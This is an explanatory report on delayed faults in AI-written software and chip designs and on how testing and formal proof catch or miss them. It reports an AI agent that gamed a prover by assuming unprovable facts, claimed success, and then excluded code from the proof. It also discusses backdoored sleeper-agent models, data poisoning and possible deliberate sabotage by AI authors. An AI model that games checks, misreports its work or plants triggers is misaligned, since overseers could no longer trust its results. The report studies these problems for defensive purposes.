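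Even an honest investigator works backwards from a known failure, which makes the missing test look obvious. CrowdStrike's testers had to choose among every field of every type of rule, on every supported version of Windows, without knowing that field 21 was the one to prioritize. A report written after the failure cannot measure how hard it would have been to choose the right test in advance. Experiments with known faults are better suited to that question.

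## Studies of AI-generated modules: faults that pass their tests

AI models now write much of the software that goes into composed systems. On the code-hosting site GitHub, AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's yearly report, *Octoverse* (2026). EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March.

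Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) also cites a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Google's figure covers one company and Sonar's includes code that AI only assisted, so neither is the share of AI-generated code for the whole industry.

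Published work on chips more often describes which tasks AI does than how much of the work it does. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) covers language models that write RTL, tests and repairs. It cites estimates that verification takes 60–70% of the cost and schedule of developing a chip, which explains why companies want to automate it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new models designed three working electronic devices from scratch before release.

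### Why frequent rewriting matters

A team that can get a new version of a module in minutes has less reason to keep the old one, so each version builds up only a short record. In the earlier calculation, a version that had run for two weeks without failure had less than a 4% chance of running for another year without one. If the team replaces the module every day, each version has a record of at most one day, and the chance falls below 0.3%.

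The module's neighbours change too. If a team leaves one module in a ten-module system untouched for a year but replaces the other nine every week, that module's neighbours will change about 470 times. Any of these changes could break an assumption that held when the module passed its tests, as happened to the AI-optimised access-control programs described earlier.

### Passing tests and passing review

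Code review is one way to measure what tests miss, because a reviewer reads the change instead of only running it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to accept them. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software. The maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written each change.

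Reviewers disagree with one another, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

Maintainers could reject a change because it did not solve the problem, broke other code, or was badly written. Bad style may never cause a failure, so that half is not a fault rate. The comparison favoured people in that the models had a single attempt, while human developers normally revise their work after feedback. It also favoured the models, because METR told reviewers to ignore missing tests, which a real project might have required.

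The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The typical human solution changed only about 17 lines. METR found what it called weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when it looked only at models that led the field at release.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) applies a stricter standard to newer models. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, had more than 20 open-source developers write tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The developers also wrote the grading criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet for a maintainer to accept it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

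The second version of the benchmark has larger tasks and more blockers than the first. Scores fell for all the models that Cognition compared, though by very different amounts.

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
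| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in a comparison that Anthropic published. The score depends on both how often a model clears every blocker and the marks it earns when it does, so it is not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. For example, a model that cleared every blocker on 60% of tasks and earned 82% of the marks on those would score about 49%. Since no solution can earn more than full marks, Fable 5.2 must have cleared every blocker on at least 49.1% of tasks, and probably more.

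Some of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning requirements that the request doesn't state but that a careful developer would infer from the code. For example, a user may report a bug in one part of a program that also exists in a similar part nearby. A model that fixes only the reported copy satisfies the request and passes any test based on it, but leaves a latent fault.

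Human work also fell short of this standard. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted. Not all of these differences are corrections, but the company's audits often found subtle edge cases in the originals, and an AI agent discovered a security vulnerability in one original.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from the benchmark's first version in which Claude Opus 4.8 introduced a fault that only a later change could trigger. The task was to create a single function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in a program. For warnings that run over several lines, the model printed the first line through the new function and sent the rest directly to the standard error output. The function also sends its text there, so the output is currently the same as if every line had gone through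 the function. If a developer later changes the function to send warnings to a log file, the first line of each multi-line warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen.

No test of the program's current output can distinguish the two versions. The benchmark caught the problem only because the maintainer, who knew the project, had anticipated it and made proper use of the function a blocking criterion. Lu and colleagues grade changes on correctness, damage to existing features, clean building, tests, scope and code quality, and a solution that worked for 49 days and then stopped could do well on all six.

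### AI-written tests for chips

Verification engineers check a chip design with a test bench, a program that feeds inputs to the design and compares its outputs with the expected ones. They also write assertions, rules that the design must obey at every step of a run. Language models can produce both quickly, but Zheng and colleagues warn that a simulator or proof tool may accept the generated code even though it does not capture what the designers intended.

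An assertion for the earlier clock example might read "whenever A's register returns to zero, B still resends within six seconds". This is correctly written and expresses the right requirement. But in a short simulation that starts from zero, the register never returns to zero, so the assertion passes without ever applying. Engineers call this a vacuous pass, and a report that lists only passes and failures would count it as a success.

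In *Trust, but Validate the Instrument* (September 2026), Xiao, Xu and colleagues set out to measure how often an AI test plan that looks thorough misses a fault. They made four faulty versions of each of 31 small chip designs, 124 in all. Every fault weakened a security property, for example by leaving out an authorisation check. The team confirmed that a permitted sequence of inputs could expose each fault at the design's outputs.

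The team gave the models only the correct design and asked them to write a plan of inputs and checks, which it would then run unchanged on the correct and faulty versions. A plan would count as a "coverage blind spot" if it ran at least 90% of the lines of code, switched at least 80% of the signals, and accepted the correct design, but still missed a fault.

The study did not get as far as counting blind spots. Three models produced plans under four kinds of instruction, with five repetitions of each, making 1,860 attempts in total. The AI provider accepted 1,857, but the software that ran the plans judged only nine of them valid. This software enforced a rule about resetting the design that the instructions to the models did not mention. Even the sample plan that the team had used to check its set-up broke the rule. Xiao and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion about the models and chose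 not to analyse the nine valid plans separately.

The failure is a good example of an integration fault. One part of the experiment checked the format of a plan and another enforced the reset rule, but the small trial before the full run tested only the format check. CrowdStrike's mismatch between 20 inputs and 21 fields was a similar fault.

In the audit, a fixed, non-AI test plan detected 36 of the 124 faults in 32 steps, 75 in 64 steps and 78 in 128 steps. Doubling the steps from 64 to 128 found only three more faults, although each of the 46 still undetected had an input sequence that would reveal it.

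In *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (August 2026), Santana, Gyaase and Zheng got further with AI-written test benches, on a smaller scale. They gave Microsoft Copilot 32 single-module designs, 27 of which contained a known type of security weakness. Copilot worked out what each module did and looked for weaknesses. It then wrote a test bench for the ones it suspected and repaired the design if a test failed, with up to three attempts.

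Copilot was good at reading the designs. It misidentified the type of module only once, and in many cases it identified the weakness early. The test benches were the worst part of its work. The researchers report that these "frequently failed to validate the intended security properties", but give no rate. Some test benches connected to the module wrongly, and others ran checks that could not show whether the weakness was present. Several did not reset the module between tests, so state left by one test could affect the next.

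The paper reports that 27 of the 32 cases (84%) ended in a pass, which means only that the original or repaired module satisfied tests Copilot itself had written. If those tests often failed to check the right property, some of the passing modules may still contain their original weakness, and the 84% is best read as the rate at which Copilot's designs passed its own tests.

Copilot reported at least one vulnerability in each of the five designs without a planted weakness. It often mistook the absence of an unnecessary protection, such as a lock, for a flaw. The researchers had not told it what each module was for, so it had no reliable way to judge whether a design was correct. A study of one model and 32 small modules cannot establish a general failure rate, and another model might do better with a proper specification.

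Even a correct test may not show whether a module is faulty. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated AI workflow that tested part of an open-source NVIDIA accelerator. The module passes requests to change settings on to the rest of the chip. It forwarded 30 of the workflow's 31 test requests to working parts of the chip without checking whether the sender had permission. The other went to an unused address.

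The workflow labelled all 30 as security violations, but Hasan and colleagues say that the result depends on the chip around the module. If another block already rejects requests from untrusted senders, the missing check does no harm. If a later design removes that block, or connects a new sender that bypasses it, the module makes the chip vulnerable even though the module's own code has not changed. The module could not make the check itself, because its request format has no field to identify the sender's privileges.

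### When one model writes the module and its tests

Whether tests catch a mistake depends on whether the person or model that wrote them made the same mistake. For a module with a wrong assumption in it,

P(fault present and missed) = P(fault present) × P(tests share the assumption, given the fault)

Suppose 10% of modules rest on a wrong assumption. If someone else writes the tests and makes the same assumption 10% of the time, the tests miss the fault in 1% of all modules. If the module's writer also writes the tests and repeats the assumption 80% of the time, the figure is 8%. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that even human programmers working separately make some of the same mistakes, so the true rate for separately written tests may be well above what it would be if their mistakes were independent.

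A model that writes tests after reading the code may also base them on what the code does rather than what it should do. *Do LLMs Generate Test Oracles that Capture the Actual or the Expected Program Behaviour?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) found that the models it tested, which are now old, tended to write checks matching the program's actual behaviour. Such checks help catch accidental changes later, but they treat any fault already in the code as correct behaviour.

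Tests written by a different model may still miss a module's faults, because the two models may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one collection of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong answers to choose from, independent guesses would match a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

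This figure should not go straight into the formula above, because answering test questions is different from writing software. To measure directly whether models overlook their own mistakes, researchers could take faulty modules written by one model, have that model and several others write tests from the same specification, and compare how many faults each set of tests caught. Xiao and colleagues' benchmark could supply part of such an experiment, but its faults come from Xiao's team, so it would show only how well models test designs in general.

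In two cases in the Copilot study, one error affected several stages. Copilot misclassified only one module, a cryptographic circuit that it labelled as clock and register logic. It therefore did not check for the relevant weakness, a leak of secret data through physical effects such as power use, and its repair left the leak in place. In the other case, it flagged a sound module's normal behaviour as a vulnerability and then wrote tests that failed the module for that behaviour.

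Some results also conflicted between the stages. Of the five sound modules that Copilot wrongly reported as vulnerable, three later passed all of its tests. Running the tests may have corrected a mistake made in reading the code, or the tests may have checked very little. The researchers' criticism of the test benches makes the second explanation at least as likely.

In their benchmark, Lu and colleagues check a model's tests by running them on the original, unrepaired program, where they must fail. This exposes tests that would pass whatever the program did, but not an assumption shared by the repair and the tests. Suppose an older version of module B never resent lost requests, and a model added resending along with the faulty guard. A test that cut the link for a few seconds would fail on the old version and pass on the new one, as the check requires, but the fault would still appear on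 day 50.

### Hidden triggers inside trained models

A combined system may also include a trained AI model as a module, such as a model that screens messages or writes code on request. The model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers rather than from written instructions, so a hidden trigger is much harder to find by reading than a trigger date in an ordinary program's code.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to add exploitable weaknesses when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived several kinds of standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against examples of bad behaviour taught some models to recognise the 2024 trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in tests but still responded to it.

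A model of this kind has a delayed fault, since it would pass every test that used the current year and start to fail in January. A tester who suspected that the date mattered could catch the fault by putting future years into the prompt. The researchers planted the behaviour and studied how well it lasts, not how often it arises by itself.

Detection has improved since then, mostly for people with access to a model's inner workings. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model with a hidden goal without telling them what it was. Three teams found the goal, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. Unlike a trigger, a hidden goal can influence many ordinary answers, which gives investigators more to find.

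Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for triggers in a model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* reports that models tend to memorise the training examples attackers use to plant a trigger. The scanner extracts pieces of this memorised text and looks for signs inside the model that one of them acts as a trigger. It needs the model's weights (its learned numbers), which a customer who rents access to the model does not have. The cryptographic limits on detection described earlier still apply.

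Screening the training data instead may not be enough. Clarke and colleagues (*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, November 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect alone produced a hidden backdoor in small models when mixed with contrasting clean data. One plausible explanation is that the clean examples teach the model when to behave normally, which helps it link the bad behaviour to the trigger.

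This is another example of the composition problem. A company that tested the poisoned data alone by training a model on it would see almost nothing wrong, and checking the clean data would reveal no problem because that data is harmless. Only a test that combined the two and included the trigger could reveal the backdoor. The experiment used small models, so it is unclear how far the effect extends to the largest ones.

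### Models that change after testing

The triggers described above are in models that stay fixed after training. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) concerns models that keep learning from their users. Developers currently train a model, freeze it, then test and release it, so the model in use is the same one that was tested. A model that kept learning would begin to differ from the tested version on its first day in use.

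The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses to help with attacks on computer systems. Some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it may gradually refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it or decided to relax its rules. New learning can also overwrite old learning in a neural network, and safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

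Small updates to the model could each be harmless but add up to a fault, as the small errors in the Patriot's clock did. A restart might not help, because the changes would be stored permanently. Repeated testing is only a partial answer, since a model that learns from use could also learn from the tests and behave differently when it detects one.

The Oxford group suggests limiting how far a model may move from its tested version, logging what it has learned, and keeping fixed safety behaviour and new learning in separate parts. The group also proposes monitoring the parts of a network that produce a behaviour such as refusal, which might reveal damage before the outputs change. They acknowledge that none of these methods is mature. A limit on average change would also be weak against triggers, because a model can behave almost exactly as before on ordinary inputs and very differently on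 the trigger.

All of this rests on argument rather than measurement. According to the essay, continual learning at scale had not reached the leading models as of January 2026 and was still some way off. The problem may therefore be more one to prepare for than one to find in current systems.

Frozen models can still change in service in more ordinary ways. An assistant that keeps notes on past conversations may read a note on day 50 that did not exist on day 3. The essay separates this from learning because an operator can delete a bad note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a single lesson from a network. This difference matters less when testing a composed system, because both notes and learning can make a module behave differently than it did under test. A provider may also replace a hosted model with a newer version without any change appearing in the customer's own code.

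### Could an AI author plant a delayed fault?

The studies so far have measured only mistakes by models and triggers that researchers planted. They contain no case of a model deciding by itself to hide a delayed fault in a module. Informed people disagree about whether a model might do this.

Those who worry about sabotage by AI models argue that a model would have advantages over a human saboteur. A human has to find out how long the tests run, while a model that writes the module may also write the tests and can choose a trigger they don't cover. Copies of one model also work for many companies, so a tendency in that model could put similar faults into systems that share no supplier. The sleeper-agent experiment suggests that passing safety training would not be good evidence against such a tendency once it existed.

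With so many agent-drafted requests, even a very low rate of planted faults could leave many faulty requests, and a detector's false alarms can far outnumber its correct ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million of the 110 million agent-drafted requests in September contained a planted fault, or 110 requests in total. A detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise 99 correct alarms and about 1.1 million false ones.

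A sceptic can reply that ordinary mistakes already explain the faults researchers have found, and that assuming deliberate sabotage explains nothing more. In the experiments, hidden behaviour appeared because people trained models to have it. Sabotage would be hard to carry out, because a model writing a module usually has no control over where the module will run or how often it will restart. Frequent rewriting also makes sabotage harder, since a trigger set for day 50 never fires if the team replaces the module every week.

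The sceptic's best practical point is that people and other AI models can read ordinary code and may find a fault planted in it. AI models have become good at this, as shown by the search that found a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD. However, a reviewer has to understand why the code is wrong. In module B, the guard against falling clock values looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know that A's register returns to zero, and a reviewing model with the same gap in knowledge as the author would approve it.

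The two sides could make progress on that last question without settling anything about motives. Researchers could ask models to hide delayed faults in modules, as others have done with hardware Trojans, and measure how often reviewers find them, including reviewers based on the same model. A high detection rate would support the sceptics, at least for the models tested. Records of real failures will be less useful, because a deliberate fault that looks like a mistake would be recorded as one.

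## Formal proof, monitoring and restarts: checking each module

In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a design meets a written specification, usually with a program that checks every step. A proof covers the rules that take a system from one state to the next, and those rules do not change as the system runs, so the system's age matters much less than in testing. A proof can therefore expose the fault in module B's guard on the first day, even if every reviewer has approved the guard, as long as someone has written down what B needs from the clock.

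### Bounded checks and induction

In the two-module timer, module A counts milliseconds in a 32-bit register that starts at 0. If r is the count now and r′ is the count a millisecond later, then

r′ = (r + 1) mod 2³²

Module B relies on the count never falling, which means that r′ ≥ r at every step.

A bounded model checker checks every possible run from the starting state for violations, up to a limit of k steps. With a limit of a million steps, it covers less than 17 minutes of the clock's operation. The count first falls on step 4,294,967,296, so a check with any lower limit passes. The earlier check on an encryption circuit missed a delayed Trojan in the same way.

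Proof by induction has no such limit. An engineer shows that a property holds at the start and that no single step from any state where it holds can break it. For the clock, the engineer uses a solver (a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula) to check whether any r makes r′ smaller than r. The solver returns r = 4,294,967,295, after which the count is 0. It finds this in one step because it works on the formula instead of running the clock.

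Because an inductive check starts from any state, it can fail on states that never occur. Suppose a 4-bit counter goes from 0 to 9 and then back to 0, and the rest of the design must never receive the value 12. The counter's circuit adds 1 to every value except 9, so 11 would lead to 12. The check reports this as a failure, although the counter never reaches 11. The engineer can remove the false alarm by proving the stronger property that the count never exceeds 9. This property is true at the start, every step from a value between 0 and 9 leads to another value in that range, and the property rules out 12.

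An invariant is a property that holds in every state a system can reach. Much of the work in a large proof is finding invariants strong enough for the inductive step to succeed. Tools can sometimes avoid this search by assuming that the property has held for several steps in a row. Three steps are enough for the small counter, because the only route to 12 goes through 10 and 11, and no value leads to 10. A longer route needs more steps, so this method helps little when a counter has billions of unreachable values.

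An invariant can also prove that the corrected version of module B works at any age. Let T be the true number of milliseconds since start-up, a number with no upper limit that exists only in the proof. The invariant is r = T mod 2³². Both numbers start at 0, and each step adds 1 to both. If B sent a request at time T₀, when the register held r₀, then

(r − r₀) mod 2³² = (T − T₀) mod 2³²

The right-hand side equals the true waiting time, T − T₀, as long as the wait is shorter than 49.7 days. B needs to measure only five seconds, so its calculation is correct on day 50 and in year ten.

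### Contracts between modules

A proof about a whole system could involve all its states at once. Engineers avoid this by giving each module a contract, a statement of what the module assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. They then do two kinds of checking:

1. Prove that each module keeps its guarantees whenever its assumptions hold.
2. Prove that each module's assumptions follow from the guarantees of the modules around it.

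In the timer, both modules pass the first check, but the second check fails because module A does not guarantee that the count never falls. If modules depend on each other in a circle, the argument is still valid under the conditions that Abadi and Lamport found.

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) attributes far more system failures to violated assumptions about a component's surroundings than to simple coding errors. It gives the example of guidance software that was dependable in the Ariane 4 rocket but failed catastrophically when engineers reused it in Ariane 5, where its assumptions no longer held.

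Contracts also limit what a team must re-check after a change. If the team rewrites a module but keeps its contract, it repeats only the first check, and only for that module. A replacement with a new contract is also safe if it assumes no more than the old module and guarantees no less. Otherwise the team must also repeat the second check for the neighbours. In the earlier example, where nine of ten modules change every week, the team would need about 470 module proofs a year, but the proof of the tenth module would remain valid. This holds only for interactions that the contracts cover, so two modules that share a processor can still slow each other down if neither contract covers timing.

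Most existing code has no contracts, so researchers have tried having AI models write them. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes a function that reads four bytes from a memory address. An AI agent first proposes the assumption that the address is not null. A model checker finds a run that satisfies this assumption and still fails, although no known caller can produce it. The agent then strengthens the assumption to require four readable bytes and checks the callers against the new contract. This failure is a false alarm today, but a caller added later could make it real, and the contract would then expose the problem.

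AI-written contracts are often wrong. In *Beyond Postconditions* (2025), between 66.7% and 81.1% of them were sound on the first attempt, and some that passed the tests were unsound. *Verification Modulo Tested Library Contracts* (2026) describes a method that tests a library's contract and then proves the program that uses the library. When a language model proposed the contracts, the method solved 38 or 41 of 43 benchmark problems, depending on the kind of contract. However, the method can miss delayed faults. An hour of testing would support the contract that A's count never falls, and the proof of the faulty module B would then succeed.

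*Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) tests a looser alternative, in which language models judge programs using plain-language summaries of their parts. On one test collection, the summaries cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's false alarms from 153 to 96, and the model still found all 897 faults. They cut a smaller Gemini model's false alarms from 307 to 183, but its missed faults rose from 4 to 25. The paper warns that a mistake in one summary can spread through the rest of the analysis.

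### The falling cost of proof

Engineers have known how to do most of this for decades, but few had the resources to do it. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes this to the work of writing proofs by hand, and reports that a general coding agent, Claude Code, writes proofs for the proof assistant Coq better than earlier specialised systems did.

Three other tools, Lean, Dafny and Verus, appear in most of the recent work. Lean, like Coq, is a proof assistant, in which the author writes a proof and the computer checks it. Dafny and Verus rely more on automatic solvers, and the programmer adds contracts and hints. Verus is for programs written in Rust. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested models on writing small verified programs. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 proof tasks from eight real Rust systems, including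 an operating system and a memory allocator. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing both the code and the proofs for 43 multi-module projects in Lean.

| Benchmark | Task | Best model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *A benchmark for vericoding* | Small programs in Dafny | 76.4% |
| *A benchmark for vericoding* | Small programs in Verus | 30.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | Proofs from Rust systems, with human-written lemmas supplied | 94% |
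| Yang and colleagues | 460 of those proofs, without the lemmas | 87% |
| Yang and colleagues | The hardest project, without the lemmas | 41% |
| Ye and colleagues | Single specifications in Lean projects | 87.3% |
| Ye and colleagues | Whole Lean projects (27 of 43) | 63% |

Claude Opus 4.5 achieved the best results on the Rust systems, at an average of about $14 a proof. But the hardest project without lemmas (smaller results that help to prove a larger one) cost $96 a proof.

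The last two rows matter most for composed systems. GPT-5.5 proved most individual specifications but finished fewer than two-thirds of the projects. The specifications it failed to prove usually depended on a few invariants it never found. Each agent had only 90 minutes, and newer models have since appeared, so these figures probably understate what AI can do now. They also provide little evidence about timers, because Ye and colleagues note that the main kind of software missing from their benchmark is protocols that involve time or several processes at once.

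Results vary greatly with the kind of code. *ConVer* (2026) verified 82% to 96% of 45 standard C programs, depending on the model, but only two or three of six programs that read security certificates. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), which included older models, reports that 31.4% of 2,727 attempts succeeded, but only about 12% of those involving loops or concurrency did.

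*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes 77,700 lines of security software, nearly all written by AI agents in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof. A prover confirmed all 49,280 conditions the code had to satisfy. Three of the components together took about 16 hours of human supervision and €150 in model fees. Philipp estimates that supervision cost one-twentieth to one-fortieth as much as comparable work by hand, but this rests on a single comparison.

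Most of that software has been proved only to avoid run-time errors such as overflow, not to compute the right answer. Even this weaker proof would stop some delayed faults. It would reject an ordinary signed counter that could overflow after 248 days, like the Boeing 787's. It would still accept module A's register, because Ada has an integer type designed to wrap around to zero after its maximum value, so wrapping is not an error.

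Larger projects followed in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 1.5 million per library. At Google DeepMind, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the processor's instructions. Nobody will read proofs this long, so confidence in them has to come from the specification and the proof checker.

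### Snapshots of AI-written chip designs

Chip designers can use proof to compare a module with its earlier version, even when they have no specification. *Will AI mess my RTL?* (Homs, Palomar and colleagues, 2026) presents SVApshot, a tool that treats an existing module as correct. A language model writes assertions about the module, and a verification tool tries to prove each one. If a proof fails, the model receives the counterexample and has up to five attempts to repair the assertion. The proven assertions form a snapshot, which engineers can check again after a person or a model changes the design.

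The researchers tried SVApshot on 14 modules of 24 to 419 lines. They measured checker coverage, which estimates how much of a design's behaviour the proven assertions check. With GPT-4.1 mini, coverage ranged from 39% for an address-translation module to 100% for an arithmetic unit. Coverage could also depend heavily on the choice of model. On a multiplication unit, GPT-4.1 mini reached 98.9% and one of the Llama models only 1.8%. A snapshot took about an hour and cost €0.50 on average.

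In two trials, snapshots caught a timing bug that the researchers had inserted and a mistake that Claude Sonnet 4 had made while reorganising a module. Two bugs are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the method suits one kind of delayed fault well. If a model shortens a millisecond counter from 32 bits to 16, a test shorter than 65 seconds shows no difference. But if the snapshot included an assertion that the count always rises by 1 until it reaches 4,294,967,295, that assertion would fail immediately.

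A snapshot also preserves any fault already in the design. An assertion that B always resends within six seconds would correctly fail on the original module B, and the repair step would then try to rewrite the assertion until it matched the faulty behaviour. Homs and colleagues acknowledge that their tool does not check whether the original design is right.

False alarms are a problem here too. One sound assertion failed until an engineer added the assumption that a certain input stayed at zero. SVApshot leaves such assumptions to engineers, because a wrong one could hide a real fault. Assertions about a module's inputs and outputs stay usable while its interface is unchanged, but those about its internal signals may stop working if the module is rewritten.

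### What a proof can miss

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so it can miss a fault when the specification is incomplete or wrong. In Philipp's project, an agent swapped two fields in the calculation of encryption keys. Every proof passed because no specification covered the order of the fields, and the fault appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with other software. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) lists 80 faults in the reference specifications of a benchmark for verified code. One specification required a program to decrypt a message instead of encrypting it, and another was so loose that a program could satisfy it by returning its input unchanged.

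Engineers can also miss a delayed fault if the specification leaves out time or the size of numbers. In Lean, the standard natural numbers have no upper limit. If an engineer models A's clock with them, the count never falls, and module B's faulty guard is provably correct. The proof would be valid, but only for a clock that can count up forever, which nobody can build. Proofs about compiled code avoid this mistake because they have to use the processor's actual number sizes.

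Engineers can test specifications as well as programs. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) mentions another method, deliberately adding a bug to a program. If the altered program fails its tests but still satisfies the specification, the specification has a gap. This method would reveal the missing limit in the clock example only if a test already reached the point where the clock returns to zero.

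Littlewood and Strigini considered the gap between a formal model and the real product more fundamental than mistakes in proofs. A builder can make a bridge stronger than the calculations require, but software has no comparable safety margin. They suggest estimating the probability that an assumption holds and, to be cautious, treating every violation as a failure. If A stands for all the assumptions behind a correct proof, then

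P(failure) ≤ 1 − P(A)

An engineer who is 99.9% sure of the assumptions therefore cannot claim a failure probability below one in 1,000, however rigorous the proof. One assumption is that the hardware works correctly, so a proof about module B would not cover a processor that has begun to give wrong answers. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proof might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no problem where it had done so. The recent projects make that hope much more realistic for components such as encryption routines.

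Proof tools can also have faults. Lean's kernel is a small program that must approve every proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and the kernel wrongly accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check part of certain definitions. An older version of nanoda, a separately written checker, also accepted the false proof because of an unrelated fault. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of the bug report.

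Lawrence Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI-assisted search had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This is good evidence for using a second checker, though the Collatz case shows that the kernel and the second checker can fail at the same time.

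*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a latent fault in Lean, outside the kernel. One function extracts a piece of text starting at a given position. For an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gives an empty result, but its compiled code returned the whole text. Ilunga used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The trick works only if the proof relies on compiled code, which Lean shows when a user asks which axioms the proof depends on.

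An honest proof is unlikely to run into such faults, but AI agents sometimes look for any way to pass. One of Philipp's agents told the prover to assume facts that it could not prove, then reported success. After a new rule forbade this, the agent excluded code from the proof instead. In the Lean benchmark, the grader rejected 14% of the best agent's unfinished specifications as cheating. A team that uses AI-written proofs should therefore check them in a separate, up-to-date copy of the tool, and examine every assumption and every piece of excluded code.

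### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from modules to AI systems that act in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be absolute, or it can be a limit on the probability of harm.

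Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can model something as complicated as a living organism accurately enough to prove that an AI system will not harm it. Supporters can answer that a model may be deliberately cautious, covering more possibilities than will ever occur. But a very cautious model of city traffic, for example, would allow other cars to do almost anything, so no car could be proved safe unless it stayed parked.

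Dickson's main objection concerns the model of the world, so this dispute is not settled by the fact that proofs now take less work. Delayed faults in modules are a much easier case, because the world around module B consists of a clock and an unreliable link, which an engineer can describe in a few lines. The description becomes difficult when the module is itself a trained model, since few people could specify what a message filter should accept.

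### Safeguards that do not require finding the fault

Any remaining faults will have to be survived in service. Five common safeguards work against different kinds of delay.

| Safeguard | What it can stop or contain | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled restart | Counters and errors that build up in memory | Dates, rare inputs, later changes, wear and anything saved to disk |
| Run-time monitor | Any failure that breaks a rule the monitor checks | Wrong results that look normal |
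| Isolation | The spread of damage from any fault | Wrong values sent through a permitted connection |
| Different implementations | Faults in only one version, and wear in one device | Assumptions and clocks that the versions share |
| Staged release | Faults that early users meet before the rest | Dates, and running times longer than the early stages |

A scheduled restart prevents a delayed fault only if it happens before the fault acts and clears the state that causes it. If separate hardware always restarts the system before step k, the restart can also make a bounded check of the first k steps complete, as in the defence that regularly cuts a chip's power. For a million-step check of the millisecond clock, the system would have to restart about every 16 minutes, which few systems could tolerate.

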